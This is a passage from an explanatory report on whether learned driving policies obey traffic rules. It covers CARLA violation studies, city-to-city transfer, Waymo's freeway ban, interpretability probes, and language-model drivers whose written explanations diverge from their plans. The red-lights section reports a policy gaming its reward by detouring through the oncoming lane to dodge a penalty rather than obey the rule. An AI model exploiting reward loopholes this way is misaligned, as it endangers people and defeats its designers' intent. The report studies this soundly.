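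At stop signs in the CARLA simulator, the policy seems to respond to approaching vehicles and not to the sign, which fits this account. A review of 117 recorded violations found that in 62%, the car had no other vehicle to yield to. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the proper place. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

When a pedestrian stood waiting at a crosswalk, the policy stopped in 39% of 64 scenarios. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in 14% of scenarios and drove across behind them in 71%, so it yielded in 85% overall. In the other 15%, it drove across in front of them. Only the scenarios where it stopped would satisfy a rule that requires cars to stop for anyone on the crossing.

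The policy showed some consideration for pedestrians without being rewarded for it, but it is hard to tell whether it was responding to the crosswalk or only avoiding a collision. Steering behind a moving object is a good way to avoid hitting it, with or without a crosswalk. Repeating the scenarios with the crosswalk hidden, as Sisask et al. did with the stop lines, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

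**Red lights.** The reward does penalise crossing the line at a red light, and the policy did learn to use the cue, but it learned to avoid the penalty rather than to obey the rule. Sisask et al. inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA. In about 16% of them, the car drove round the line in the oncoming lane, since the line covers only the lane that enters the junction.

At the maximum reward weight, the policy loses 1 point for crossing the line at a red light, while it loses about 0.025 points for each tenth of a second it drives against the direction of a lane. A detour through the oncoming lane therefore loses fewer points than crossing the line, as long as it takes less than four seconds and the car doesn't hit anyone. A policy that ignored the colour of the light would have no reason to make the detour.

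The other 84% of the violations occur because the training reward and CARLA define the red-light rule differently. In these cases, the car had already crossed the line when the light turned red. The training reward allows this, but CARLA counts a violation if the car isn't yet fully inside the junction.

These results concern one small network with about a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow's. Its driving scores on the three sets of CARLA routes were between 17 and 29, compared with 92 to 99 for Gigaflow. Sisask et al. believe that Gigaflow's reward treats red lights in much the same way, but Gigaflow ran very few of them, so the loophole doesn't affect every policy. They suggest an additional penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red.

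### Moving to a new city

The strongest evidence that a policy has learned general rules would be that it drives well in a place where it has never practised. Gigaflow did this on the nuPlan and Waymax maps, but it was not tested on individual rules. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani et al., 2026) studied a harder transfer, from Boston to Singapore, where people drive on the other side of the road.

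NOMAD started with a policy trained by imitation on 3,200 nine-second scenes from Boston. It then trained copies of the policy in a simulator built from Singapore's lane map, speed limits and typical traffic density. The reward was 1 point for reaching the goal and −0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. A penalty like the one in SPICED kept the policy close to the original Boston policy. The method used no recordings of human driving in Singapore and took 72 hours of GPU time.

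| Policy, tested in Singapore | Reached the goal | Realism score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Boston drivers | 42% | 0.680 |
| Imitation of Singapore drivers | 55% | 0.701 |
| NOMAD, range of best versions | 87–94% | 0.757–0.770 |

Most of the gain came from staying on the road. The car left the road in 0.9% of drives, down from 36.0%, and collided in 0.7%, down from 3.9%. A policy that also had 3,200 recorded scenes from Singapore did only slightly better than NOMAD.

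These numbers show that a policy can adapt to a new city without local demonstrations. They are weaker evidence that it transferred general driving rules from the first city, because NOMAD practised for a billion steps on Singapore's map before the test. When Wang and colleagues gave the policy the same kind of extra practice in Boston and then tested it in Singapore, it improved on the 42% but stayed far below NOMAD. They conclude that what a policy learns by self-play is largely specific to the city where it practises.

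A policy trained to imitate drivers in Singapore kept to the left when placed in Boston and met another car head-on after 3.6 seconds. It had learned to drive on the left, but not the more general rule of driving on the side that local traffic uses. After practice on Boston's map, the policy kept to the right in the same scene.

The 42% figure also overstates the effect of moving from Boston to Singapore. The imitator trained in Singapore failed in 45% of its drives there, so much of the Boston policy's trouble probably came from too little data rather than the unfamiliar city. Reaching a goal within nine seconds is also a limited test, because a car can do it without giving way to anyone.

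### When the ordinary rules are suspended

Roadworks also test whether a driver who has learned to stay in lane can recognise when that rule no longer applies. Cones can close a lane that the map shows as open, and a police officer can stop traffic where the markings allow it to continue.

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the cars had repeatedly driven into active work zones and that one had tried to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back traffic. Fortune reported in November 2026 that several cars had entered a construction closure and that Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted. The department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred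 from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that California's restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems.

The cause may not be public. The cars may not have detected the cones, or they may have detected them and planned a path through them anyway. A map or a route instruction could also have overridden what the sensors picked up. Only some of these explanations would mean the networks had failed to learn when a rule stops applying, so we can't determine from the incidents what Waymo's networks have learned.

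### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also examine a network's internal activity, the numbers it computes between its inputs and its output. They can train a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates a fact, such as the position of another car, from these numbers. A successful probe shows that the activity contains that information. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the activity and check whether the plan changes.

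Jeon and colleagues used both methods. Their probes predicted where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later. Before a collision, the imitation policy's activity began to distinguish the area close to the car only in the last second. That is too late to stop for a car travelling at 10 metres per second, which needs two seconds if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The policy trained with PPO showed a similar pattern, although there were far fewer collisions to study.

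They then altered the internal prediction for one vehicle, to place it in the car's path or to correct a mistake. This changed the planned path, as read by another probe, in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation policy and 37 of 58 for the PPO policy. Both networks therefore make some use of their predictions about other vehicles, which any rule about giving way requires. The researchers didn't test whether the cars then drove more safely.

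Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites a network's activity as a list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can name. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) applied the tool to a network that plans five seconds of driving from a front-camera image, a route instruction and the car's recent motion.

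Their most relevant experiment comes close to the ideal test of whether a policy uses a cue. They used an image editor to turn a green light red in a camera image, and kept the instruction and past motion the same. In the example they present, a few features changed sharply and the plan switched from driving on to a full stop. Adding a stop sign to another image shortened the planned path. The image editor may have altered other details too, but the result is good evidence that this network can respond to the light itself.

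The link between the features and braking was much weaker. Gagvani and colleagues amplified individual features that had responded to red lights, stop signs or pedestrians, and checked whether the car braked more. Braking changed in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so one explains about 3% of the variation in the other. If the network has a rule for red lights, it isn't stored in a few features that directly trigger braking.

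The same method can expose causal confusion. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) studied GTRS, a network that predicts a separate score for each part of driving, such as progress, collisions and obeying traffic lights. It found a group of features that activate when a car is ahead. These affected the collision score, as they should, but one of them also affected the traffic-light score. A close car ahead often means a junction, so the network had learned to treat a close car as a sign of a junction.

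An ordinary benchmark would hardly reveal such a shortcut. GTRS already scored 0.999 out of 1 for obeying traffic lights, so any failures the shortcut causes there must be rare. Scenes where the two cues conflict, such as a red light on an empty road, would be more informative.

Motzkus and Bernhard also switched off three features they suspected of harming the scores. The overall score rose from 0.50 to 0.59, but the progress score fell from 0.64 to 0.54. The car drove more cautiously and left the road less often, and its traffic-light score hardly changed.

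### Rules that a model can state

Some recent driving networks build on language models. They write a short explanation of the scene and of what the car should do, and output a path. Such a model may state a traffic rule correctly and still not obey it.

In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this connection with Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model from Nvidia. They placed a stationary obstacle in the car's lane in the CARLA simulator and compared each scene with an otherwise identical one without it. The planned path ran into the obstacle in 58.1% of samples, even though a probe could detect the obstacle from the model's internal activity almost without error.

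The researchers also took a car stopped eight metres ahead and turned it sideways. The share of written explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the average length of the planned path changed by only 41 centimetres. Turning the car changes the image as well as the explanation, so this comparison doesn't isolate the explanation's effect. In a separate test on 120 recorded scenes, they swapped only the explanation, which affected the planned speed less than removing any other input did.

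The plan depended most on the car's recent speed. Removing that information changed the plan's forward motion roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. This resembles the dashboard light example, since past speed usually correlates with the right speed in human driving. The fault rarely shows up in ordinary recordings because human drivers seldom approach a stationary obstacle at speed. In recorded scenes with a stationary object near the car's path, mostly parked cars at the kerb, only 2.5% of the plans hit it.

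The model could brake. Without retraining it, Cercola and colleagues added a term that pushed the path away from the obstacle during generation. In 24 closed-loop test scenes where the car had to brake for a stopped vehicle, the unmodified model hit the vehicle in 13 and the modified model in none. The added term used the obstacle's exact position. In scenes from new locations, replacing that position with an estimate read from the model's own activity worked nearly as well, cutting the share of plans that hit the obstacle from 65.0% to 11.7%.

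Other studies have found similar results. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) gave driving models contradictory explanations for the same scene, such as a need for emergency braking and a need for hard acceleration. It found that the planned paths were nearly identical whenever the models also had images or the car's past motion. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) found that the direction a model states, left or right, doesn't reliably predict which side its path ends up on.

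These experiments concern hazards and manoeuvres more than traffic law. The Highway Code study by Dagda and colleagues deals with traffic law more directly. Before rule training, their network failed every applicable check for giving way to pedestrians, although it had learned to generate explanations of the car's surroundings, what they meant and what the car should do. The researchers don't report whether the explanations in those scenes called for slowing down, so it isn't known whether they included the rule that the network's driving broke.

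The demonstrations may also have contributed to the failures, since Dagda and colleagues note that their expert didn't always follow the Highway Code. Rule training fixed the pedestrian failures, but tests that removed single rules suggest that the network partly just learned to brake more.

Two benchmarks now focus on traffic rules. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) pairs a wide range of traffic signs with closed-loop scenes and automatic checks, on the grounds that planners with high scores on other benchmarks can still break basic rules. *DriveCombo* (2026) builds simulated scenes from written rules, including scenes where several rules apply at once or conflict. Such scenes are a good test of whether a network has learned abstract rules, because it is unlikely to have seen every combination in training.

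Developers are also trying to make models' explanations match their driving. *Commit2Drive* (2026) describes several systems that reward a model during training when its explanation and its path agree. A model could earn that reward by changing either one, so agreement doesn't ensure that the car obeys the law. *Commit2Drive* notes that, for guarantees, developers still depend mainly on rule-based checks outside the network.
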